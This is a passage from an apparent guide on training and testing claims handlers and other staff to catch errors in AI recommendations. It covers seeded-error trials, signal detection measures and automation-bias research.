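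Even a good list of patterns will leave many errors unexplained. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five groups above their cut-off for the older model GPT-3.5-turbo, which together contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one such group, with 11.2% of its errors. Training that covered only that pattern would leave handlers unprepared for almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors, so they also need to know how to check a recommendation that fits no pattern.

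### Whether teaching patterns helps

Mozannar and colleagues tested their lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with help from an image-recognition system. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| | Blurred images | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
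| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons raised accuracy on the images by 5.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain, but made no detectable difference on the exam questions. Everyone, including those without lessons, saw a summary of the system that included its average accuracy. The experiment therefore comes close to the insurer's choice of whether to add specific lessons to general information.

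Stringham and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure on exam questions. The software may have described the patterns badly, or team accuracy may have been the wrong thing to measure. A participant could learn that the model was unreliable on a subject, rightly distrust it, and still get the question wrong because she didn't know the answer either. People working alone scored 52.8%, so this must have happened often.

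In their own study, 20 people looked at 20 exam questions and said for each whether they would use the AI. They then learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting where the model would fail. The average gain was large, at 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

The gain was uneven across subjects. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions those descriptions didn't fit. A clerk could make the same mistake by sending every form with a handwritten signature to manual handling, when only handwritten dates and amounts cause errors. The practice cases therefore need near misses, such as a typed form signed by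 hand.

The study is weak evidence about ordinary staff. The researchers first tried online workers, but many answers in a pilot made no sense or showed that the worker had misread the instructions, so they recruited doctoral students in language technology and their friends instead. The study had no comparison group, so it can't rule out that seeing the same questions a second time was enough to help. Participants also only said what they would do, with no deadline and nothing at stake.

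The two results are compatible, but they are relevant to different controls. Predicting where a system will fail is the main skill in limit awareness, so the Stringham study gives some support to the handwriting lesson. Team accuracy is closer to what human oversight has to achieve, and the evidence on it is one gain and one null result. The insurer has an advantage that both studies lacked, because an experienced handler who distrusts a recommendation can usually work out the right answer herself.

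### Practice cases and the pass standard

Mozannar and colleagues used a lesson format that other trainers can copy. The learner works through a case with the AI's answer in view, then finds out whether she and the AI were each right. She learns the wider pattern only after that, from a short description, figures for how well people and the AI do on such cases, and more examples. At the end, she repeats every lesson whose case she got wrong.

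Practice should resemble the job. The NRC guide says that a test should require the same action as the learning objective, so if the objective is to control a flow of water by hand, testing only the setup of the controls is not enough. By the same rule, a handler who has to overturn wrong denials should practice overturning them on the normal screen and at the normal pace. Asking her to define automation bias would not test whether she can do that.

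The mix of cases matters too. Trainers are inclined to fill a course with errors because they want people to catch them. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people used an AI system less after they saw it make more errors. A handler who has just worked through 30 cases, half of them with wrong recommendations, may come to doubt an assistant that is right 96% of the time. Telling handlers the real error rate and including plenty of sound recommendations should reduce that risk.

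Handlers add errors when they overturn sound recommendations, so the pass standard needs to limit these errors as well as missed ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Some ways of presenting the advice led to better decisions, but only because participants followed it more often. A single score for correct decisions would not have shown that they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

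The limit on wrongly overturned recommendations has to be very low because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. To hold each kind of mistake to 40 a month, handlers could overturn no more than about 0.4% of the right recommendations. That is hard to achieve, so the insurer may decide to have a second person check each overturned recommendation.

A pass mark also needs to be based on enough cases. A handler who misses 10% of wrong denials in the long run, twice the limit, would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in eight. Combining the results of all five handlers gives 100 cases and a better estimate for the team, which matters because the treatment plan depends on the team's total. Individual scores still help to decide who needs more practice. Hidden test errors can help to show whether people keep up the standard in daily work.

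### When to train again

Nuclear plants revisit their analysis of what to teach when certain events occur, rather than waiting for the annual course. In the NRC guide, these events include poor plant performance, feedback from trainees, lessons from operating experience, and changes to equipment, procedures, job roles or regulations. An AI deployer needs at least three such triggers: a new version of the model, a new use and an incident.

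New versions matter most because they can make a correct lesson wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes how users learn over many interactions which cases a system handles well, and considers how to update the system without upsetting those expectations. An update can upset them even if it improves average accuracy. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared old and new versions of small open-weight models. Every update raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but also turned some right answers into wrong ones. One model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, such as the new model's confidence, and none was the best predictor of these reversals across all tasks and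 updates. The insurer therefore cannot rely on a confidence score to identify which of its lessons an update has made wrong.

The effect of an update can also depend on how the product uses the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive models grade search results and compared the grades with human ones. On one dataset, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% under one set of instructions and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% under another. Grading search results is very different from handling claims, but the finding suggests that the insurer will not be able to tell from a provider's published benchmark scores what has changed in its own assistant.

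Updates can also come quickly. Yu and colleagues note that Google released four versions of Gemini Flash within three and a half months in 2026, and they recommend rechecking the instructions at every update. An insurer that runs its course once a year could be teaching the weaknesses of a model it replaced three versions ago.

The insurer can keep a few hundred closed claims with settled answers and run each new version on them before switching. It then recalculates coverage and the error ratio for each pattern and updates only the lessons that need it, since retraining everyone at each release would be excessive. The contract should require the provider to announce new versions in advance so that the insurer has time to run this test.

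Suppose the new version misreads only 10 of the 200 handwritten forms. The error ratio drops from 0.67 to 0.05, and clerks who follow the old lesson send 190 claims a month to be worked by hand for no benefit. Someone needs to tell them to stop, but the insurer would discover the improvement only if it kept testing the assistant on handwritten forms, because its clerks no longer give the assistant any in their daily work.

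A new use can invalidate the training even if the model stays the same. If the insurer starts running travel claims through the assistant, the exclusions, documents and likely errors will be different, and the handlers may be too. The insurer should then go back to the treatment plan and start again from the first step.

After an incident, the insurer should find out why the handler let the error through before sending everyone on the course again. If she had never seen that kind of error, the insurer should add it to the practice cases. If she noticed it but lacked the authority to overturn the recommendation, another course will not help. When training is the remedy, the NRC guide suggests choosing a measure of success at the same time, such as a reduction in how long a piece of equipment is out of service over the next 12 months. The insurer might choose the number of denials reversed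 on appeal.

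## How to measure whether training changes behaviour

An employer can test whether training has changed how its staff work by putting known errors in front of trained and untrained people during normal work. A useful test counts both the errors each group catches and the sound output it rejects.

### Four levels of evidence

Trainers often sort the evidence about a course into four levels, which Donald Kirkpatrick, an American specialist in workplace training, proposed in 1959.

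| Level | Question | Evidence at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Did people find the course useful? | Feedback forms |
| Learning | What do they know, or what can they do, at the end of it? | A quiz, or practice cases |
| Behaviour | Do they act differently at work? | The share of wrong denials that handlers overturn |
| Results | Is there less harm? | Wrong denials that reach customers |

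Completion rates satisfy some of the rules on training but fall below even the first level. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect checks under the EU's AI Act to fall somewhere between checklists and tests. A checklist might ask whether the overseer "has received adequate training", which an employer can quickly tick. In a test, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while an assessor counted the errors they caught. Such tests are expensive and need staff who know research methods, and their results may not generalise well to a different workplace.

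A quiz measures learning, and so does asking people to predict where a system will fail. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that someone can know that models hallucinate and still miss a hallucination in their own work when time is short. Online quizzes are also weak because staff can paste the questions into a chatbot.

Results matter most to customers. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. But results are hard to attribute to a course. The insurer's customers might receive fewer wrong denials because the provider released a better model, or because fewer pipes burst in a mild winter. Training affects behaviour more directly, so behaviour is usually the better level to test,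 with results as a check.

### Why people's own ratings mislead

Many measures of AI skill rely on people's ratings of their own skill. Peh and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which tested performance.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) compared such ratings with how well people performed. In the first experiment, 246 people used ChatGPT on 20 reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. On average, they got 13.0 right but believed they had got 16.5 right. Their confidence was also a poor guide to whether a given answer was right, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones.

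The participants then rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more (correlation 0.21) but did not score higher (−0.06). A second experiment, which offered a bonus for accurate estimates, gave nearly the same correlations among the 245 people who used ChatGPT.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The data don't support so strong a claim. One part of the literacy questionnaire had a correlation of 0.2 with overestimation, which accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, and the other two parts had weaker links or none. Nobody received any training. People who overrate their scores may also overrate their knowledge of AI, which would produce the same pattern. It is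 also unclear whether using AI made people overconfident, since participants in the second experiment who worked without it overestimated their scores by about as much (3.9 points, against 3.8 with ChatGPT).

People can also underestimate themselves. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people in which every group, on average, predicted a final test score that was too low, by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of six. An employer therefore cannot correct self-ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. Even if the insurer's handlers finish a course confident that they can spot a wrong denial, the insurer does not know how many they will spot.

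Trust ratings are also a weak measure of behaviour, since people may rely on a system they distrust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found, among 729 search results, 22 peer-reviewed studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when it was right and resisted it when it was wrong. Twenty of the 22 recruited novices, so there is little research of this kind on experienced staff such as claims handlers.

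### A measure for each control

Each control needs a measure of what staff do, and most need a second measure to catch staff who improve their results on the first by refusing everything.

| Control | Main measure | Count alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Share of wrong recommendations that handlers overturn | Share of right recommendations that they overturn |
| Limit awareness | Share of out-of-scope claims that staff work by hand or pass to a specialist | Share of ordinary claims that they keep from the assistant |
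| Data-entry discipline: confidentiality | Share of claims with restricted records where restricted data reaches the assistant | Share of those claims where staff leave out details the assistant needs |
| Data-entry discipline: input quality | Share of required fields that staff fill in and that match the documents | Claims held up by needless questions to customers |

Passing a case to someone else is sometimes the wrong answer. Peh and colleagues propose a scoring scheme that counts it as a false alarm when a person holds, refuses or cancels something that no written rule forbids. If she has a doubt, she should take it to whoever owns the decision. Similarly, a clerk who escalates every untidy form should not get credit for escalating the handwritten ones.

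The choice of denominator can hide a problem. Suppose 1,000 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly claims arrive with medical records, and restricted details from ten of them end up in the assistant. The insurer's limit applies to claims with records attached, and among those the rate is 1%, ten times the limit. Dividing by all claims instead gives 0.1%, which appears to meet the limit.

Software can search prompts for policy numbers and dates of birth, but it may miss a diagnosis that a handler describes in ordinary words, so someone also has to read a random sample. If a reader finds no restricted data in 300 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper 95% limit with no cases in *n* checks is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. A reader also has to check input quality, because a form with 3 March in the date field would pass a completeness check even if the pipe burst on 3 April.

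### Separating discernment from suspicion

A handler can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists first developed for problems such as reading a radar screen, tells the two apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. The calculation starts from two rates:

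H (hits) = wrong recommendations rejected ÷ all wrong recommendations

F (false alarms) = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

From these come *sensitivity*, written d′, and *response bias*, written c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A person with a d′ of 0 rejects right and wrong recommendations equally often, and d′ rises as she gets better at telling them apart. The value of c is positive if she leans towards accepting recommendations and negative if she leans towards rejecting them. Some papers, including *Beyond AI advice* (2026), reverse the sign of c, so anyone comparing studies should check which convention each one uses.

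Suppose the insurer is choosing between two courses, with these invented results:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 1% | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| After course A | 70% | 3% | 2.41 | 0.68 |
| After course B | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 |

Both courses help handlers catch 80 more of the 400 monthly errors. But handlers who took course A also overturn 192 more sound recommendations a month. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, has hardly changed, and they have mostly become more suspicious. Course B improved handlers' sensitivity. The courses would look equally effective in a report that gave only the catch rate.

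Overall accuracy can mislead in a similar way. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares two designs for AI support and warns that people can perform equally well with both yet need different amounts of evidence before deciding, and so make different errors.

A neutral bias is not always the best one. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for how much evidence a person should need before rejecting something, which in words is:

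evidence needed = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (value of treating a right one correctly ÷ value of treating a wrong one correctly)

A result of 1 corresponds to a c of 0, or neutral bias. The insurer's right recommendations outnumber the wrong ones by 24 to 1, so neutral bias would be best only if catching an error were worth 24 times as much as leaving a sound recommendation alone. That might be true of a wrong denial that leaves a family without a roof. For a small overpayment, handlers should lean towards approving the recommendation.

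A handler who sees few cases may catch every error or none, and z is infinite at rates of 100% and 0%. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases, so that 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

An overseer's low sensitivity may come from a lack of information rather than a lack of skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between having access to the signs of a problem and being able to notice them.

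### A short text that made students more suspicious

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, report both rates from an experiment. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The training text explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, and students spent about four minutes on it. The comparison group read only the general introduction, which took less than a minute. Everyone then worked on eight mathematics puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four recommendations were right and four were wrong.

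| | Comparison group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance (accepted wrong advice) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Under-reliance (rejected right advice) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| H (100% minus over-reliance) | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| F (same as under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The students who read the training text became more suspicious of the advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected somewhat more of the wrong advice and a lot more of the right advice.

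Puppart and Aru did not calculate d′ or c, so the values in the table are recalculated from group averages. The sample was small, and each student judged only eight recommendations. The fall in c is about twice its standard error and the fall in d′ is about equal to its standard error, estimated roughly from the published spread between students and treating the two rates as independent. The greater suspicion is therefore fairly well supported, but the apparent loss of discernment could easily be chance, and there is no sign of a gain.

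Puppart and Aru considered whether learning about ChatGPT's flaws had made students more likely to reject its advice in general, but thought this fitted the results poorly because over-reliance should then have fallen too. It did fall, by seven percentage points, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. A general shift towards rejecting advice therefore still seems a reasonable explanation.

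If the insurer's handlers rejected recommendations at the students' rates, the training text would lead them to catch about 29 more errors a month and overturn about 1,700 more sound recommendations. Handlers whose assistant is right 96% of the time would probably reject recommendations far less often than students whose advice was wrong half the time.

The text looked successful on Kirkpatrick's lower levels. Its readers were more likely than the comparison group to say they now knew better how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so an evaluator relying on a feedback form would have recommended the text.

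How long students took would not have been a good substitute for watching their decisions either. Students who spent longer on wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on right recommendations also rejected more of them. An insurer that rewarded slow reviews might therefore get more rejections of right recommendations as well as wrong ones.

People who reject bad advice can still get the answer wrong. The students rejected wrong advice 69 times but solved the puzzle correctly in only 22 of those cases. The insurer should therefore record whether a handler overturned a wrong recommendation and, separately, whether the final decision was right.

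### Designing a test at work

GovInsider's opinion piece *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* sensibly demands that any organisation that relies on reviewers show evidence that the reviewers can catch realistic failures under their actual working conditions.

Five handlers are too few for a convincing trial, for reasons explained below, so suppose the insurer's parent company has 30 who use the same assistant. It could run the test as follows:

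1. Draw lots to split the handlers into two groups of 15.
2. Train the first group in February.
3. Place known errors, or *seeded errors*, in both groups' work in March and April.
4. Train the second group in May.
5. Repeat the test in October with new errors.

Drawing lots to decide who trains first matters because managers might otherwise pick the weakest reviewers, who would probably improve somewhat even without the course. The second group serves as the comparison while it waits. Everyone eventually takes the course, so the delay is easier to defend to staff than leaving half of them untrained.

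Because the second group's training is only delayed, no untrained handlers are left for comparison in October. The company could then compare each group with its own earlier results, but a drop could come from harder cases as well as from fading skill. To reduce this problem, it could prepare two sets of seeded errors, give each set to half of the handlers in spring, and swap the sets in autumn. If the company most wants to know whether the effect lasts, it could delay the second group's training until after the October test, provided it can accept the risk of leaving those handlers untrained for so long.

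The company should count all 15 people in each group, including those who skip the course or click through it. Puppart and Aru dropped five students who had read the training text in under 30 seconds. This helps show how the text affects people who read it, but it removes careless readers from only one group. An employer needs to know what happens when it assigns a course to its staff, some of whom will not pay attention.

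Both groups also need to use the same version of the assistant at all times. If the provider updates it in April, the company should switch both groups on the same day and analyse the results from before and after the switch separately.

### How many errors the test needs

Suppose untrained handlers catch 50% of wrong denials, and the company wants to be able to detect a rise to 70%. The usual formula for comparing two percentages is:

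n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.7, and p is their average, 0.6. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. Each group needs about 93 judgements of wrong denials. Halving the difference between p₁ and p₂ roughly quadruples that number.

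Wrong denials make up 1% of the assistant's recommendations, so each group would have to review about 9,300 recommendations to encounter 93 of them naturally. Handlers could do that, but nobody would know which 93 were wrong until specialists had reworked all 9,300 claims. Seeding errors avoids this rework because the company already knows where they are.

False alarms are easier to measure and mostly don't need seeding. When a handler overturns a recommendation, the decision leaves a record, and a specialist can check whether the recommendation was correct. A missed error leaves no such record, so the catch rate needs seeding. Detecting a rise in false alarms from 1% to 3% takes about 770 correct recommendations per group, and normal work supplies far more than that.

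The figure of 93 assumes independent judgements, and judgements by the same person are not independent. A handler who never opens the policy wording will miss one misapplied exclusion after another, so her twentieth miss adds little information. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (judgements per person − 1) × similarity within a person

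The intraclass correlation measures how similar one person's judgements are to each other. It runs from 0, when they are no more alike than those of different people, to 1, when they are identical. If it is 0.1 and each handler gets 20 seeded errors, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, so each group needs about 270 judgements instead of 93. Fourteen handlers would be enough, so groups of 15 leave a small margin.

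Adding more errors per person helps less and less. At the same level of similarity, each group needs at least ten handlers even if every one of them judges thousands of seeded errors, so the insurer's own five handlers could never provide a reliable answer. Testing them could still reveal a large problem, such as a whole team missing nearly every wrong denial, and the insurer would not need a comparison group to know that its control is failing.

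If handlers sit together and share what they learned, the company may have to randomly assign whole teams to training instead of individuals. This reduces the effective sample size further, because people in the same team tend to work alike.

Some errors are too rare or too serious for this kind of comparison. No realistic test can show that a course cut data leaks from 0.2% of claims to 0.1%. The company can instead create situations that tempt people to make the mistake, such as an injury claim whose only summary is in a restricted record, and see how staff handle them.

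### Planting errors and taking them out again

Seeded errors should resemble the assistant's real errors. The company can take them from mistakes it has already found, and should include some that the course did not cover, or the test will measure only whether handlers remember the examples. Twenty seeded errors over two months amount to one in 200 of the recommendations a handler sees. That raises the error rate from 4% to about 4.5%, which is probably too little to change how suspicious handlers are.

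Asking the AI model to make the mistakes may not work. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed the test. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied. Their evidence on test design comes mostly from simulated candidates, and they work for an institute that is developing a commercial test, but others can easily check this finding.

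A seeded denial must never reach a customer. The safest method is to copy a closed claim with a settled answer, remove the customer's identity, and change the recommendation on the copy. The company then needs several safeguards:

- a hidden label on each copy, which makes the payment and letter systems refuse to process it;
- contact details that lead to the test team, in case a handler rings the customer or the plumber;
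- someone outside the claims team who holds the full list and accounts for every copy each day;
- a rule for stopping the test at once if a copy goes missing;
- deletion of the copies from claims statistics, handlers' targets and any data that the provider uses to improve the assistant.

The company should first try all of this on a few copies. It should also avoid testing when a storm has doubled the workload, because time spent on false claims would delay real ones.

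Staff who know about a test may work more carefully than usual. If both groups do so, the comparison is still fair, but the company learns how well handlers can review claims rather than how well they normally do. Puppart and Aru avoided this by telling students the experiment was about motivation, and revealed its real purpose afterwards. An employer has more to lose from deception, and in some countries it must consult staff representatives before it monitors people in this way. A reasonable compromise is to announce that seeded errors will appear during the year without saying when or in which claims.

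Specialists can rework a random sample of ordinary claims to check whether handlers catch natural errors as often as seeded ones. If handlers catch 80% of seeded errors but only 50% of natural ones, the seeded errors are too easy or people have learned to recognise them. Managers should keep individual results out of pay and disciplinary decisions, because handlers who fear for their jobs will warn each other whenever they find a seeded error. The catch rate will then depend on how fast the warnings spread.

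## Experiments on training people to check AI output

Researchers also run experiments with planted errors, usually on students or paid volunteers in sessions of an hour or two. Employers can learn different things from these experiments, depending on the comparison group. A few researchers have compared people who took a course with people who took none. Others compared a warning with no warning, or gave everyone the same course and varied the errors. Some results seem to contradict each other only because the experiments addressed different questions.

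### Doctors with 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

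Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which doctors had received the errors. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first choice was the correct diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group, a difference of 18.3 points after adjustment.

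These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case they affected. Participants didn't have to look at the recommendations, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

All the doctors in the trial had taken the 20-hour general training course. They lost 14 points when given bad advice, but untrained doctors might have lost 30 points, or the same 14. An employer can conclude that the training did not make doctors immune to bad advice, but not that it had no effect.

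Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source misleads doctors. Qazi and colleagues did not give a third group the same errors from another source, such as a colleague's handwritten note, so their trial cannot show that doctors defer to AI in particular. The harm is the same either way for a hospital that relies on the doctor to catch the error, but the objection matters more for deciding what to teach. If a colleague's mistake would mislead doctors just as much, they need practice testing a diagnosis against the evidence more than lessons on how language models work.

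Another possibility is to change what doctors see on the screen. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, tested one such change.

### Telling people to be careful

The simplest form of training is a warning, and psychologists were testing warnings long before chatbots existed. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 students did tasks modelled on flying an airliner. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong or miss things, and that the gauges were always right.

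On six occasions, the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted. On average, the students followed the aid on 3.92 of the six. Only one student never followed it, and 23.1% followed it every time. The aid also failed to announce six events, and students using it missed 2.44 of them on average. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Someone can therefore believe that a machine is wrong almost one time in five and still act on its advice without looking at the gauge.

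The experiment shows that a warning is not enough, but it doesn't show whether a warning helps a little, because everyone who had the aid also got the warning. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared people who received a warning with people who did not. Participants sorted pictures of fictitious tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled each sample and was consistently wrong about one type, which made up 10 of the 60 samples. The table gives the share of those 10 that participants got wrong while they had the AI's advice.

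| Experiment | Participants | Warning | Errors with warning | Errors without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| 2 | 198 | AI systems can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | about 30% |
| 3 | 243 | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% |

The warnings helped in the first two experiments. They also did no visible harm in the first, where warned participants were just as accurate as unwarned ones on the samples that the AI had labelled correctly. But when the third experiment repeated the second with the same message, the difference between warned and unwarned participants almost disappeared. People in the third experiment who never had the AI's advice got only 4% of the samples that the AI had mislabelled wrong, so the warning prevented almost none of the errors that the advice caused.

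The warning may have had some effect later. When the researchers switched the AI off, the error rates were 15% for people who had seen the warning, 24% for those who had not, and 6% for those who had worked alone throughout. Only the group without the warning was still significantly worse than the people who had worked alone. However, the two groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

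Vicente and Matute also recommend quoting an AI system's error rate instead of its accuracy. In the first experiment, a third group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct. This group got 20% of the critical samples wrong, compared with 13% in the group that read about errors, but the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant. Quoting the error rate takes no extra work, so an employer may as well do it, without expecting much from it.

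*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested a stronger message. Its 131 participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, or pictures into real and AI-generated ones, first alone and then with simulated AI advice. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then recovered. All participants heard that the AI was good but could make errors. Half also heard that human intuition was a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that they should remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

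The extra instruction did not help. Peters and Scharlau used d′ to measure how well people told the two kinds of picture apart. With the AI's advice, d′ rose by 0.85 in the group told to be cautious and by 0.89 in the other group. The cautious group accepted 44% of the wrong advice and the other group 46%, a difference too small to mean much. The cautious group gained slightly less from right advice, and this difference was clearer. The researchers ran four versions of the experiment, and the results of only one suggested a benefit.

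Participants noticed when the advice got worse. TRR 318, the Paderborn University research programme that includes the study, reports that their trust fell with the quality of the advice and did not return to its original level when the quality recovered. A sentence at the start of the session added little to what they were learning from the errors.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent, since Vicente and Matute compared a warning about errors with no warning, whereas Peters and Scharlau compared an urgent warning with a mild one. Telling people that the AI makes mistakes might sometimes help a little, while more emphasis adds nothing. But in an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Many chatbot users have seen that notice so often that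 they probably no longer read it.

### Practising with a machine that fails

A small experiment found a more striking result for practice with failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. The students could check all of this against tank levels, gas flows and other readings, but they had to click to see each one, and it disappeared after ten seconds.

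The students first practised finding and managing faults by hand. On the second day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students but did not report two of the ten faults for the other half. The students in the second group wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter used their notes to tell them how well they had done.

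In the test that followed, the students dealt with 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid was reliable for the first nine and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked this fault until the system had reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had practised with failures. The researchers analysed only 23 students, so 18.2% is probably two people out of eleven, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

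The aid missed another fault a little later, and this time the two groups did about equally well. Only 22.2% of the students without practice overlooked it, compared with 18.2% of those who had practiced. The students without practice had learned nearly as much from one real failure as the other group had from the training. The advantage of practice was that the first failure happened in a lesson. For an insurer, that could mean a claims handler sees her first convincing but wrong denial on a practice claim instead of on a family's real claim for a burst pipe.

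For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but named the wrong cause. About 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, and the proportion was nearly the same in both groups. Practice with an aid that missed faults had apparently not prepared students for a wrong diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) exposed people to wrong diagnoses during practice. Afterwards, they checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it could fail, but they did not check the system any more often while the aid was silent. Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the function of the aid they have seen fail but keep trusting its other functions.

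It is uncertain how strict this limit is. The 2006 finding about silent periods came from an exploratory analysis, and the 2008 experiment was too small to detect a moderate benefit. A researcher would need about 41 people in each group, by the formula for comparing two percentages, to be reasonably sure of detecting a fall from 74% to 44% in the share who follow a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues had only 11 or 12 in each group, so some of the caution could have carried over without showing up in their results.

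An employer should still plan for the narrower effect. The claims assistant can recommend a wrong denial, which a handler sees and can question. It can also fail to refer a suspicious claim to a specialist, and then nothing on the screen prompts her to look. If she practices only on wrong denials, she may get better at catching those and keep missing the claims the assistant should have referred.

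The simulation also recorded which readings the students checked. During the first nine faults, when the aid was still always right, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis checked 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who followed it. The habit of checking seems to have helped students catch the error, although the more careful students may simply have been better at the task. However, a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to disprove it, and either misread the readings or gave them too little weight.

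An insurer would therefore benefit from recording whether handlers open the policy wording, but the record would not show whether they understood what they read. A trainer could check this by asking a handler to point to the sentence that settles the claim.

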